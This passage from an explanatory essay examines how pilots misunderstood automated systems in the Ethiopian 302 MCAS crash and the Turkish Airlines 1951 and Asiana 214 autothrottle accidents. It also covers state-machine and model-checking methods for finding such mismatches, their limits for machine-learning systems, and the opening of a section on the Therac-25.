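The FAA did not expect the notices to remove the danger. According to the House Committee, an FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that MCAS, left unchanged, could cause up to 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

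### The flight of 10 March 2019

At 8:38:44 local time, seconds after takeoff, the left angle-of-attack sensor failed. Its reading rose to 74.5 degrees while the right sensor showed about 15. The captain's stick shaker started and continued until near the end of the flight. His display showed falsely low airspeed and altitude, with red and black stripes marking the speed as dangerously slow. A caution light for the anti-ice system also came on because the sensor's heater had lost power.

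Pilots memorize the response to a stick shaker, which is to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, and lower the nose. The captain lowered the nose but then tried three times to engage the autopilot. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau considered whether he was following Boeing's training manual, which recommended making maximum use of automatic flight to reduce workload in an abnormal situation, or had taken the words "manual flight only" to mean that the autopilot would fix the fault. The BEA thought that his first, premature attempt might instead reflect rapidly rising stress, but the recording does not establish which explanation is correct.

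The third attempt to engage the autopilot worked, at about 1,000 feet above the ground. MCAS could not act while the autopilot was on, but the autopilot was also using the false data. One of the computers had calculated a minimum safe speed of more than 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed, and the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate towards that speed. It disconnected after 32 seconds, while the aircraft was descending at about 1,400 feet per minute and the flaps were retracting.

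The false angle-of-attack reading also affected the engines. The autothrottle should have reduced thrust after takeoff, but it left thrust at the takeoff setting without any warning. The Ethiopian investigators found that no manual or checklist described this possible effect of a bad reading. The November bulletin did not mention it either.

MCAS issued four commands, the first as the flaps finished retracting. The stabilizer positions below come from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau and SKYbrary and use the same units as those for Lion Air 610, where zero is full nose-down.

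| Time | MCAS command | Stabilizer | Crew's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:40:00 | 9 seconds nose-down | 4.6 to 2.1 | The captain trimmed nose-up for 2 seconds, to 2.3 |
| 8:40:22 | about 7 seconds nose-down | 2.3 to 0.4 | The captain trimmed nose-up for 9 seconds, to 2.3 |
| 8:40:43 | nose-down, without effect | no movement | The crew had already used the cutout switches |
| 8:43:21 | about 5 seconds nose-down | 2.3 to 1.0 | Both pilots pulled on their columns |

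During the second MCAS activation the captain said "cut", in a mixture of Amharic and English, and then told the first officer to trim with him. The first officer asked twice whether to use the stabilizer trim cutout, and the captain agreed. By about 8:40:38, 38 seconds after MCAS first acted, the crew had turned off the trim motor, a step the crew of Lion Air 610 never took.

But the aircraft was still far out of trim. The captain had reversed the second MCAS activation but almost none of the first. His nine seconds of trimming had moved the stabilizer by 1.9 units, so at the same rate he would have needed about 11 more seconds to return it to 4.6, its position before MCAS acted. He stopped trimming after the ground proximity warnings stopped. With the switches set to cutout, his electric trim no longer worked either.

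For the next two and a half minutes the crew pulled on the columns with an average force of 94 lb. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and sank when only one did. At 8:41:21 the overspeed warning sounded, but the captain's display still marked his speed as dangerously low. He asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not, tried for a few seconds to turn the trim wheel by hand, and said that did not work either.

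At 8:42:54 both pilots read out "left alpha vane", the label on the panel for the left angle-of-attack sensor. The warning was about the sensor's heater, but the sensor itself had failed four minutes earlier. A pilot who knew that MCAS depended on that sensor, and remembered it at that moment, would have had strong reason to expect MCAS to activate again if the trim motor came back on. The crew did not discuss the connection. Fourteen seconds later the captain said "put them up", and the voice recorder picked up a click like the sound of the cutout switches returning to normal.

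The flight recorder then logged two short nose-up inputs from the electric trim switches at about 8:43:11, roughly half a minute before the recordings ended. It registers these inputs only when the cutout switches are in the normal position, so the motor must have had power again. The inputs moved the stabilizer slightly, from 2.1 to 2.3 units. The pilots also tried unsuccessfully to engage the autopilot.

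MCAS activated again five seconds after the last trim input, as it was designed to. Around the end of that activation, the nose dropped from half a degree above the horizon to almost eight degrees below it in three and a half seconds. The recordings stopped at 8:43:44, when the aircraft was travelling at about 500 knots with its nose more than 40 degrees down. Nobody knows why the last trim inputs were so short. The motor could still move the stabilizer, and MCAS would not have interrupted an input while the captain held the switch, so a long input might have restored control.

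### Why the trim wheel was so hard to turn

The trim wheel in the cockpit moves the stabilizer through cables and a long screw. Without the motor, the pilot has to turn the wheel by hand against the force of the air on the tail. When the stabilizer is too far nose-down, the pilot has to pull the column to keep the nose up. This raises the elevators, the hinged panels along the stabilizer's rear edge, and the air pushing on them makes the screw harder to turn in the direction the pilot needs. Pulling harder on the column therefore makes the wheel harder to move.

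Speed makes this worse, because the force of air on a surface, for a given shape and angle, grows with the square of the speed:

F = ½ × ρ × v² × S × C

Here ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the surface and C a number that depends on its shape and angle. Going from 220 to 340 knots multiplies the force by (340 ÷ 220)², or about 2.4.

The Ethiopian investigators tested the manual trim wheel in a flight simulator and on a flight control test rig. They used the same amount of mistrim at 220 knots and at a higher speed, with a pilot pulling on the column. A single turn was extremely difficult even at 220 knots, and the crew needed about 40 turns to bring the aircraft back into trim. The investigators concluded that the pull on the column, rather than the speed, made the wheel so hard to move. Their test does not quite support this, because if the forces needed at both speeds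 were more than one person could comfortably manage, the difference between them would have been hard to feel. The test does suggest that slowing to 220 knots would not have been enough by itself to make the wheel manageable.

Boeing's training manual described two remedies. Both pilots could turn the wheel together, but the captain needed both hands on the column to keep the aircraft from diving. Or the pilots could relax their pull on the column, turn the wheel while the load was lower, and then pull up again, which pilots call the roller coaster technique. This requires letting the nose drop on purpose, and the aircraft was only about 1,500 feet higher than the airfield when the crew used the cutout switches.

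Earlier practice may have misled the pilots. The investigators, quoted by AeroInside, suggested that simulator sessions had probably given the pilots confidence in the runaway stabilizer procedure and the trim wheel, but the forces on this flight were far higher than pilots could expect in training or normal operations. A crew that had practised only with a wheel that turned easily would not have known how important it was to finish trimming electrically first.

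### The dispute over the crew

Ethiopia's investigators named repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause and called its activation "unrecoverable". The contributing factors they listed all concern the aircraft's design, Boeing's analysis of it, and the training and information Boeing supplied. They wrote that the bulletin and the directive gave pilots additional guidance but did not have the intended effect of preventing another MCAS accident.

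The American and French investigators accepted that MCAS had played a central part in the crash, but argued that the report said too little about human factors. The Ethiopian bureau omitted the NTSB's comments from the final report, so the NTSB (2022) published them on its own website. The NTSB (2023) added further objections a month later. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) called the public disagreement a rare split among the authorities in an accident investigation.

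According to SKYbrary's summary, the NTSB believed the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures that existed at the time. It wanted the report to list the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and their management of thrust as causes, alongside MCAS. It also wanted the report to name as a contributing factor Ethiopian Airlines' failure to prepare its crews to respond as the bulletin and the directive described.

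The BEA concentrated on the 76 seconds between the sensor failure and the first MCAS activation. The crew did not complete the stick shaker procedure or begin the checklist for unreliable airspeed. Under that checklist, they would have switched off the autothrottle and set engine power to 80% while the flaps were out, instead of keeping it at roughly 94%. With less thrust, the plane would have flown slower later on, and the control column and trim wheel would have been easier to move. These procedures predated MCAS, and pilots could have followed them without having heard of it.

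The BEA's point about thrust is strong, and the word "unrecoverable" is hard to defend for the period before the crew cut off the motor. But the crew may not have noticed the alert that called for the airspeed checklist. Boeing calculated that messages about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes appeared on both displays, but neither pilot mentioned them, and the BEA concluded that the crew most probably did not see them. The captain was meanwhile dealing with the stick shaker, the anti-ice caution and an autopilot that would not engage.

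The evidence on electric trim is also mixed. Pilots who later tried to reproduce the flight in Boeing's engineering simulator found it instinctive to keep trimming until they had relieved the force. But they were reconstructing a known event, and acknowledged that such a long input was unusual in routine flying. The Ethiopian investigators noted that pilots normally hold the switch for two or three seconds, which is close to what the captain did at first.

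The parties even disagreed about the sensor. The BEA cited the sensor's manufacturer, which concluded from tests and modelling that only an impact, most likely with a bird, could explain the data. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau pointed to electrical and flight control faults in the months before the crash and wrote that a bird strike could not explain them. Those earlier faults do not rule out a bird strike on the day of the crash, and the disagreement has little bearing on what the pilots knew.

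### Written notice without practice

One crash cannot prove that notices do not work and that only simulator training does, though this one is sometimes cited as proof. Nobody knows whether either pilot had read the bulletin closely, so the problem may have been delivery. Pilots already learned the runaway stabilizer procedure before November 2018, so the first officer may have suggested the cutout switches because of the notices, his ordinary training or both. There is also no comparison crew that met the same failure after practising it.

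The case does support the narrower conclusion that the FAA and Boeing needed the notices to work for every crew, including one with a very inexperienced first officer, and had not tested whether they would. The pilots of flight 302 found the right switches quickly, but they cut off the motor before they had finished trimming and then restored it without trimming enough. Boeing had put the correct order, trimming first and then cutting off the motor, in a note that departed from the checklist pilots knew. A practice session would have let them feel the column grow lighter as they trimmed and how stiff the wheel became if they stopped too soon.

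Even a well-trained crew would have had a lot to deal with. Practicing with the trim alone would not have taught pilots that the autothrottle could stay at takeoff thrust without a warning, because neither the manuals nor the notices mentioned it.

### Training before the aircraft returned to service

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019. In January 2020 Boeing stopped trying to spare pilots simulator training, after airline pilots in simulator tests often failed to use the correct emergency procedures. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

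The FAA set out the new requirements in its Flight Standardization Board report, the document that defines the training for each type of aircraft. Pilots had to study MCAS and the revised checklists on the ground, and then complete exercises in a full flight simulator. These included:

- manoeuvres near a stall in which MCAS worked normally, so that pilots could see what it was for
- a runaway stabilizer that they had to bring under control with the trim wheel
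- flying an approach and a go-around while trimming by hand
- a false high angle-of-attack reading after takeoff, with the unreliable airspeed that it causes

The last exercise put pilots in much the same situation that the crew of flight 302 faced in their first minute, including the alarms that Boeing had left out of its original tests of MCAS.

The FAA and its counterparts in Europe, Canada and Brazil also tested the proposed training and procedures before approving them, using airline crews of differing experience in simulators near London's Gatwick Airport in September 2020. This was a better check than relying on test pilots, who know aircraft unusually well and may know what to expect. After an investigation, the US Senate's commerce committee alleged in December 2020 that Boeing staff had coached FAA test pilots during an earlier simulator test of reactions to an MCAS fault. The FAA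 replied that the committee's report contained unsubstantiated allegations.

Training alone does not explain the MAX's later record, because Boeing changed the aircraft at the same time. Besides limiting MCAS and making it compare both sensors, Boeing added a monitor that lets the two flight control computers detect and stop a faulty trim command. It separated some of the wiring to the stabilizer and made the "AOA DISAGREE" alert work on every MAX. It also changed the procedure for that alert, which had previously required no action from the crew. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, the procedure now directs them to the checklist for unreliable airspeed. A single failed sensor should no longer set off the sequence that pilots now practise for, so the aircraft's later record does not show how well they would have handled it.

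### The load reduction device

Pilots of the same aircraft model later encountered another automatic function whose effects they had not been taught. This was the load reduction device, a purely mechanical part in the engines. If a bird strike or a broken blade throws an engine's fan badly out of balance, the device gives way like a fuse. The fan can then turn around a new centre, which reduces the vibration passing into the aircraft.

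The device activated on two Southwest Airlines flights in 2023 after birds struck an engine, near Havana in March and near New Orleans in December. It worked as intended, but its activation also let oil leak into the hot air inside the engine. These airliners take their cabin air from the engines, so smoke from the oil reached the people on board. On the Havana flight, the right engine was damaged and smoke entered the passenger cabin. On the New Orleans flight, smoke filled the cockpit because it came from the left engine, which supplies most of the cockpit's air. Both aircraft landed safely.

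Pilots can stop the smoke by closing the valve that takes air from the damaged engine. Pilots who don't know about the device might reasonably suspect an electrical fire or some other source first, and thick smoke can make the instruments or a checklist hard to read. Boeing revised its manuals after the two flights to explain the device and what happens when it activates.

The NTSB considered a change to the manuals insufficient. It issued urgent recommendations in its June 2025 report, AIR-25-03, that regulators make sure airlines tell pilots about the possible smoke. It also called for a modification to protect the air supply and a review of related engines on other aircraft. By then, Boeing and the engine's manufacturer, CFM International, were developing software to close the valve automatically when the device activated. Until an aircraft has that software, its pilots have to recognise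 the smoke and close the valve themselves.

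## Turkish Airlines 1951 and Asiana 214, where pilots misunderstood the autothrottle

Pilots can also misunderstand a system they know about and use on every flight. On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, killing nine people. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall at San Francisco International Airport, and three passengers died. Both aircraft lost speed during the approach while their pilots expected the autothrottle, which did not use machine learning, to maintain it. Nobody had told the Turkish Airlines crew which sensor the autothrottle relied on. The Asiana captain who was flying did not realise that the autothrottle would not correct a low speed in HOLD mode.

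### What an autothrottle does

An autothrottle is a computer that moves an aircraft's thrust levers, which control engine power. The pilots usually select a speed, and the autothrottle adjusts thrust to hold it. It works alongside the autopilot, which steers. On an instrument approach, the autopilot keeps the aircraft on the glide path, a radio beam that slopes down to the runway at about three degrees, and the autothrottle controls the speed.

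This division of work can hide a loss of thrust. An aircraft needs roughly constant lift to stay on the glide path. Lift is proportional to the square of the speed multiplied by the lift coefficient, C, which rises with the angle of attack. If the engines give too little thrust and the speed falls, the autopilot raises the nose, which increases C and keeps the aircraft on the path. On flight 1951, the speed fell from the 144 knots the pilots had selected to about 109 knots when the stall warning began. To produce the same lift, C had to rise by a factor of (144 ÷ 109)², or about 1.75. But C has a maximum, and the wing stalls if the angle of attack increases beyond the point where C reaches it. Until then, the aircraft stays on the glide path, and pilots can detect the problem only from the speed, the raised nose and the position of the thrust levers.

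An autothrottle has several modes, and in some of them it does not hold a speed. Pilots can read the current mode on the flight mode annunciator, a strip of short labels at the top of each pilot's main display.

### The false height on flight 1951

The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). The aircraft was arriving from Istanbul with 128 passengers and seven crew. The first officer, who was flying, had about 4,000 hours in the Turkish Air Force, but this was only his 17th airline flight on the 737, and the captain was instructing him. A third pilot was in the cockpit to warn them of anything they missed.

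A radio altimeter measures height above the ground by bouncing a radio signal off it. The 737-800 has two, and during the descent the left one began to show a height of −8 feet. Investigators never found out why. The altimeter's computer marked the reading as valid, so the crew received no fault warning. The autothrottle normally used the height from the left altimeter, and would have switched to the right one only if the left had registered a fault.

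The false reading led to the loss of speed as follows:

1. Air traffic control kept the aircraft at 2,000 feet and turned it towards the runway so late that it was above the glide path. The crew had to descend and slow down at the same time.
2. The crew selected a mode called vertical speed to descend more steeply. The autothrottle should then have held the selected speed and displayed "MCP SPD".
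3. Leaving 2,000 feet completed the conditions for a different mode. The flaps were far enough out, the autopilot was no longer holding an altitude, and the height reading was below 27 feet.
4. The autothrottle entered this mode, called retard flare, which it normally uses just before touchdown. It pulled the thrust levers back to idle and displayed "RETARD".
5. The right autopilot, which used the correct height from the right altimeter, continued to follow the glide path and raised the nose as the speed fell.

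At first, the crew wanted idle thrust, because the steeper descent had pushed the speed up to 174 knots and a 737-800 has difficulty slowing down while descending. In a separate study for the Board, *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, Dekker (2009) calculated that the speed fell for 100 seconds and that the first 70 matched what the pilots expected. The thrust levers should then have moved forward to hold the speed, but they stayed at idle. The crew therefore had to notice that something had not happened, which people find much harder than noticing a change.

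The speed fell below 144 knots at a height of 750 feet. Over the next 24 seconds or so, the two pilots worked through the landing checklist and moved the speed brake lever in and out of position three times, while the third pilot handled messages to and from the cabin crew. At 126 knots, the frame around the speed reading turned amber and began to flash. Nobody reacted until the stick shaker warned of a stall, at 460 feet.

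The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward within a second of the warning. They were about halfway forward when the captain took control, and the first officer probably let go of them. The autothrottle, still in retard flare mode, pulled the levers back to idle. The crew then disconnected it but did not push the levers fully forward until nine seconds after the warning started. By then the aircraft had stalled at about 350 feet, too low to recover. All three pilots, one cabin crew member and five passengers died.

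### What pilots could learn from the manuals

The 737 used the label "RETARD" for two modes with very different consequences:

| Label | What the autothrottle does | Does it protect the speed? |
|---|---|---|
| MCP SPD | Moves the levers to hold the speed the pilots selected | Yes |
| RETARD, in a descent | Pulls the levers to idle, then changes to ARM | Yes, after it changes to ARM |
| ARM | Leaves the levers to the pilots | Yes, down to a minimum speed |
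| RETARD, before touchdown | Keeps the levers at idle and pulls them back if a pilot moves them | No |

Boeing's operations manual listed only one RETARD mode, followed by ARM. A pilot who relied on that list and saw "RETARD" would expect the autothrottle to intervene before the speed became dangerous. In a normal automatic landing, a second label, "FLARE", helps distinguish the two RETARD modes. It did not appear on flight 1951 because the autopilot was not landing the aircraft.

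Pilots also could not learn from the manuals that the autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter whichever autopilot was flying. Their training suggested the opposite, because each autopilot uses the altimeter on its own side. In an exam from another organisation that trained 737 pilots, Dekker found a question about what happens when the first officer's radio altimeter does not work. The correct answer was that pilots should not use the right autopilot. A pilot could reasonably infer that if the left altimeter was faulty, it was enough to use the right autopilot. The Dutch Safety Board traced the autothrottle's dependence on the left altimeter to the original 737 design, which gave priority to the captain's instruments.

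In January 2004, Boeing warned airlines that if a radio altimeter was not working, they should not use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for the approach and landing. But the warning was in the Dispatch Deviation Guide, which airlines consult before departure when a part is already broken. The altimeters on flight 1951 had no recorded fault before takeoff, so the crew had no reason to open the guide.

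After the crash, the Board asked Boeing whether the same rule should apply during flight. Boeing replied that an emergency checklist has to start from a fault that pilots can readily identify, and this one triggered no alert. It also argued that the second altimeter was there as a backup, so a rule against using the affected systems would deprive crews of usable equipment. The lack of an alert is a good reason not to write a checklist but a weak reason to tell pilots nothing, because they can recognise such a fault only if they already know about it. The second argument holds only if the backup takes over, and on this flight the autothrottle never switched to the right-hand altimeter. The Board thought Boeing should have sent pilots a bulletin in 2004 and then added the information to the operations manual.

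### What Boeing knew about earlier faults

Turkish Airlines had been reporting radio altimeter problems, including negative height readings, to Boeing since 2001, and other airlines had them too. Boeing and the airlines treated the problem as a maintenance matter, and mechanics replaced antennas and fitted seals against moisture.

In June 2004, Boeing's Safety Review Board discussed two flights from the previous year on which readings of −7 and −8 feet had put the autothrottle into retard flare at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing decided that this was not a safety problem, because the fault was very unlikely to occur below 500 feet and pilots had enough warnings to intervene in time. A New York Times review, reprinted in the NZ Herald, noted that Boeing later made similar assumptions about pilots when it assessed MCAS, which also depended on a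 single sensor.

The number of reports that reached Boeing was small. It received about 13,000 a year on this generation of the 737, and from 1999 to 2008 only seven described an unwanted retard flare. Flight recordings suggest that the underlying fault was far more common than reports implied. The accident aircraft had recorded 148 false heights in its previous 1,143 flights. The Dutch Safety Board assumed an average of three hours per flight, which gives:

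1,143 × 3 ÷ 148 ≈ 23 flight hours per false height

On two of this aircraft's recent flights, the autothrottle had also gone into retard flare. Neither crew recorded it in the technical log, either because mechanics could not reproduce it on the ground or because it did not recur on the flight home. One of the pilots explained that the altimeter had never shown a warning flag. Turkish Airlines' safety department received 550 reports from flight crews in 2008, and none mentioned the altimeters or an unexpected "RETARD".

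Boeing did not tell pilots that a false height reading could cut the thrust, partly because it had few reports of this happening. Pilots who did not know that a false reading mattered had little reason to report one.

The usual way of calculating risk also made the fault look rarer than it was. Analysts divided the number of events by total flying hours, although an unwanted retard flare can happen only during an approach. If approaches made up a twentieth of flying time, for instance, the rate per hour of approach would be 20 times the rate per flight hour.

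From 2006, Boeing delivered new aircraft with software that allowed retard flare only when the two altimeters agreed to within 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, could not use this software because they had another manufacturer's autothrottle. The FAA did not make the software mandatory on the aircraft that could use it. Turkish Airlines therefore flew 737-800s that responded differently to the same fault, and its pilots did not know this. In a bulletin after the crash, Boeing told them only that the autothrottle used the left altimeter on "some" 737s. Tests for the investigation showed that the new software could not always prevent an unwanted retard flare.

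### How much the missing fact explains

The Dutch Safety Board and Dekker agreed that the crew could not have worked out how the false height reading would affect the autothrottle, but they gave different weight to what the pilots did next.

The Board concluded that the altimeter fault led to the loss of thrust, and that the aircraft stalled because the crew failed to monitor its speed and nose attitude and did not carry out the recovery procedure correctly. It also thought the captain should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet, as the airline's rules required. At that height the engines were at idle, the aircraft was too fast, the flaps were not yet in the landing position, and the crew had not done the landing checklist.

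Dekker put the most emphasis on what the pilots had learned. The captain had almost 11,000 hours on the 737, and the airline's training on the type was longer than at the other organisation Dekker examined. If this was not enough, he reasoned, few airlines could assume that their own crews were safe. He also cited evidence that pilots generally do not monitor modes closely. In a 2001 study by Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens, pilots did not look at 40% of unexpected mode changes within 20 seconds. In another study, which Dekker co-wrote, eye trackers recorded crews on 12 flights. The crews followed the official procedure for checking and calling out a mode change in only 29 of 512 cases.

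Dekker suggested that the crew may have flown with the right autopilot to keep the automation away from the faulty altimeter, but this is speculative. The first officer was flying from the right-hand seat, and shortly before the approach he tried to engage the left autopilot as well, which does not fit an attempt to isolate the left side. It is better established that the pilots had no reason to suspect the autothrottle.

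The pilots could have survived the fault without understanding it, because both main displays showed the falling speed. The crews of the two earlier flights landed safely without diagnosing it. Understanding the fault would have helped sooner, during the descent, when the false height repeatedly set off a landing gear warning. The captain remarked "radio altimeter", so he seems to have known which instrument was wrong. If he had also known that the autothrottle depended on it, he could have switched the autothrottle off before the approach and controlled the thrust by hand.

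After the crash, Boeing advised crews to monitor speed, attitude and modes carefully. Dekker objected that Bainbridge had shown people are bad at such monitoring, and that a single sensor could still cause the same failure. In December 2009 the FAA published additional training scenarios for the 737, including the effects of false radio heights.

Dekker also explained why pilots knew so little about the system. Until the 1960s, airlines taught pilots in detail how an aircraft's parts worked. Trans World Airlines then introduced shorter training for its first DC-9s, limited to what pilots needed to know to operate them, and other airlines followed. This led to a rule of thumb that pilots do not need to know about anything they cannot see, touch or affect. By this rule, they did not need to learn about the link between the altimeter and the autothrottle, because they can neither see nor touch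 it. But if they had known about it, they could have pressed a disconnect button.

### The mode change on Asiana 214

The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) is the official account of the San Francisco crash. The flight carried 291 passengers and 16 crew. An experienced captain who was new to the 777 was flying, and an instructor sat beside him as the monitoring pilot. They were making a visual approach, in which pilots judge the descent mainly by looking at the runway.

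The aircraft was too high, so the captain selected flight level change (FLCH) mode to descend faster. In this mode the autopilot flies towards the altitude set on the control panel. The crew had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb. The captain disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers to idle and lowered the nose. When he moved the levers, the autothrottle changed to HOLD.

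In HOLD, the autothrottle's motors disengage, and the engines produce whatever thrust the pilot has set. Cox, a senior air safety investigator at the NTSB, explains that Boeing added the mode for convenience. On older aircraft, a pilot who wanted to briefly adjust the thrust had to disconnect the autothrottle first. The 777's autothrottle stops controlling the thrust when it senses that the pilot has moved the levers. Cox calls HOLD an exception because the autothrottle otherwise works throughout the flight. A pilot who has learned the general rule but not the exception will expect the autothrottle to add thrust when the aircraft gets too slow.

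The crew came close to cancelling HOLD by accident. Each pilot has a flight director, which displays guidance on where to point the nose. With the autopilot off, switching off both flight directors returns the autothrottle to a mode that controls speed. The captain called for the flight director to be off, and the crew switched off each one, but according to the NTSB the two were never off at the same moment. Some pilots informally switched both off and on again on circling approaches, where an aircraft flies around to line up with a different runway, but not on visual approaches. Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this practice. The Lion Air 610 crew were in a similar position when they stopped MCAS by extending the flaps, without knowing why it stopped.

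The aircraft dropped through the correct path at about 500 feet, descending at 1,200 feet per minute with the engines still at idle. Neither pilot made the callout due at 500 feet. At 90 feet and 110 knots, the instructor said "speed" and pushed the thrust levers forward, but too late to clear the seawall. Three passengers died, but 99% of the people on board survived.

All four parts of the probable cause given by the NTSB concern the crew:

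- They mismanaged the descent.
- The captain unintentionally switched off automatic control of the speed.
- They did not monitor the speed adequately.
- They were slow to abandon the landing after they realised that the aircraft was too low and too slow.

The first contributing factor the NTSB listed was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately, making a mode error more likely. Others included poor communication between the pilots about the automation, inadequate supervision by the instructor, and fatigue. The NTSB told Asiana to reinforce its procedures for operating the mode control panel and making the related callouts, and to revise how it qualified instructors.

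Asiana criticised the design of the autothrottle. According to AIN (2014), an aviation trade publication, Boeing replied that the crew had "numerous cues" from what they could see and feel, and should have abandoned the approach. Boeing was right about the cues, but they do not explain why the captain expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed. His misunderstanding contributed to the crash in two ways. He did not realise that he was switching off speed control, and afterwards he had less reason to watch the speed.

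AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014) describes the problem as already well known among 777 pilots, who called it the "FLCH trap". Pilots pick up word-of-mouth knowledge gradually, by flying with colleagues who have it, so a captain still learning the aircraft is the least likely to have heard it.

The display on Asiana 214 showed the word "HOLD", so a pilot who knew what that meant could have seen that the speed was unprotected. On the Turkish Airlines 737, a better manual alone would not have been enough, because the display used one word for both a mode that protected the speed and a mode that did not.

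### Checking a manual against the machine

Engineers can search for gaps like these before an accident. Asaf Degani, a NASA researcher, and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, described a way to do this with state machines in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). A state machine is a list of the states a system can be in, with rules for which events move it from one state to another.

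The analyst writes one state machine for the automation and another for the operator's picture of it, based on the manual, the training and the display. The analyst also sorts the states into classes that matter for the operator's task, such as "speed protected" and "speed not protected". The check then has four steps:

1. Start both state machines together and record the pair of states.
2. Apply every possible event to both, and record each new pair that results.
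3. Repeat this from each new pair until no more appear.
4. Mark every pair in which the two states belong to different classes.

Suppose the automation is in state q and the operator's model is in state p. An event e moves the pair to (δ(q, e), π(p, e)), where δ represents the automation's rules and π represents the rules in the operator's model. C(q) is the true class of the automation's state, and D(p) is the class the operator believes it belongs to. There is a fault if some sequence of events can lead to a pair for which C(q) ≠ D(p).

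A much simplified version of the Asiana autothrottle shows how this works. The automation has four states:

- SPEED, in which the autothrottle holds the selected speed.
- CLIMB, in which the autopilot controls speed with the nose.
- HOLD, in which neither protects the speed.
- OFF, in which the autothrottle is switched off and does not protect the speed either.

The operator's model has only two states, ON and OFF, and the operator believes that the speed is protected whenever the autothrottle is on. The check produces this sequence:

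| Event | Automation | Operator's model | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | SPEED, protected | ON, protected | Yes |
| Pilot selects flight level change with a higher altitude set | CLIMB, protected | ON, protected | Yes |
| Pilot disconnects the autopilot and pulls the levers to idle | HOLD, not protected | ON, protected | **No** |
| Pilot switches off one flight director | HOLD, not protected | ON, protected | **No** |
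| Pilot switches off both flight directors together | SPEED, protected | ON, protected | Yes |

Four automation states and two operator states make eight possible pairs, but only four can occur, because switching the autothrottle off moves both models to OFF. One of the four is a fault, in which the automation is in HOLD while the operator's model is ON, and two ordinary actions are enough to reach it. The analyst can find this fault by checking the pairs, without guessing in advance where the problem lies.

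The result also helps in choosing a fix. Boeing could explain HOLD in the manual and in training, which would add it to the operator's model, and the check would then show no disagreement. Or Boeing could change the autothrottle to leave HOLD when the speed falls too low.

For the 737, the operator's model comes from Boeing's list of modes, in which RETARD leads to ARM and the speed is protected. The automation has a second RETARD state without that protection, and the check would flag the pair. Boeing would have to change the display as well as add the missing state to the manual, because both states show the same label and the operator can only keep track of states that look different.

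Degani and Heymann look for two other kinds of mismatch. An event may change the automation's state in a way the operator's model omits, or the operator's model may include a change that the automation cannot make. They applied the method to the autopilot of a modern airliner.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, took a similar approach in *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002). A model checker is a program that checks every state a system can reach for violations of a rule. Rushby used one called Murphi on a known problem with the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner.

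The problem had appeared in a NASA simulator study. A crew was climbing to 5,000 feet, with the autopilot set to level off there. As the aircraft approached that altitude, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode for levelling off. Moments later the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which returned the autopilot to an ordinary climb and cancelled the instruction to level off. The aircraft flew past 5,000 feet. Rushby gave the pilot a simple mental model, in which an instruction to level off stays in force until the aircraft levels off. Murphi found a sequence of events that broke this expectation. Engineers can use such a sequence to change the design or the training material, then run Murphi again to see whether the problem has gone.

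### Limits of the method

The check compares the automation with a written version of the operator's beliefs. Pilots forget rare exceptions and turn frequent experiences into general rules, so their mental models can be wrong even when the manual is complete. An analyst can test several likely misunderstandings, but must first think of them or find them by interviewing and observing pilots.

The analyst must also decide what can go wrong outside the automation, and the model will leave out any fault that nobody has imagined. Suppose someone models the condition for retard flare as "the aircraft is below 27 feet". The check will find nothing dangerous, because an aircraft at that height is about to land and no longer needs protection from a low speed. The problem appears only if the condition is "the altimeter *reads* below 27 feet", which can happen at any height. Boeing's engineers could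 have included such readings, because they knew by 2004 that they occurred.

The number of possible states also makes the analysis difficult. A system with 30 independent on-off settings has 2³⁰ of them, or more than a billion. Model checkers can handle large numbers, but analysts usually have to simplify the system and may leave out the detail that matters. The method also doesn't measure how likely a mismatch is or whether a busy crew will look at the display in time. The pilots of flight 1951, for example, did not read their speed during the checklist, and even a perfect manual would not have made them do so.

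These limits are much more serious for machine learning. Engineers gave the autothrottle a short list of modes, but a program that has learned to detect disease in scans has no equivalent list of how it behaves in different situations. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, each with 4,096 possible shades, the number of possible images has about 947,000 digits. Nobody can sort these into a few classes that a radiologist could remember. Retraining the program can also change which images it gets wrong without changing its controls or display.

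Researchers can prove some facts about learned systems. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of small neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting many numerical weights. The networks came from a prototype system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each had only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so the researchers could write the required behaviour as ranges of numbers. There is no comparable way to write "this scan contains a tumour" as ranges of pixel values.

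Developers can still use Degani and Heymann's method on the ordinary software around a learned component. That software determines whether the component is on, which version is running, what happens when an input is missing, and what the operator sees in each case. Many of these conditions form a short list, and a check could find, for example, that a screen looks the same whether the AI has found nothing in a scan or has not examined it. Developers have to test the learned component itself on many examples and tell operators how often it fails and on what kinds of cases.

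## Therac-25 and the error messages its manual did not explain

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six known patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Three died from the overdoses. The machine's operators saw messages such as "Malfunction 54", which their manual did not explain, whereas a pilot could learn what "HOLD" meant on the display of Asiana 214.

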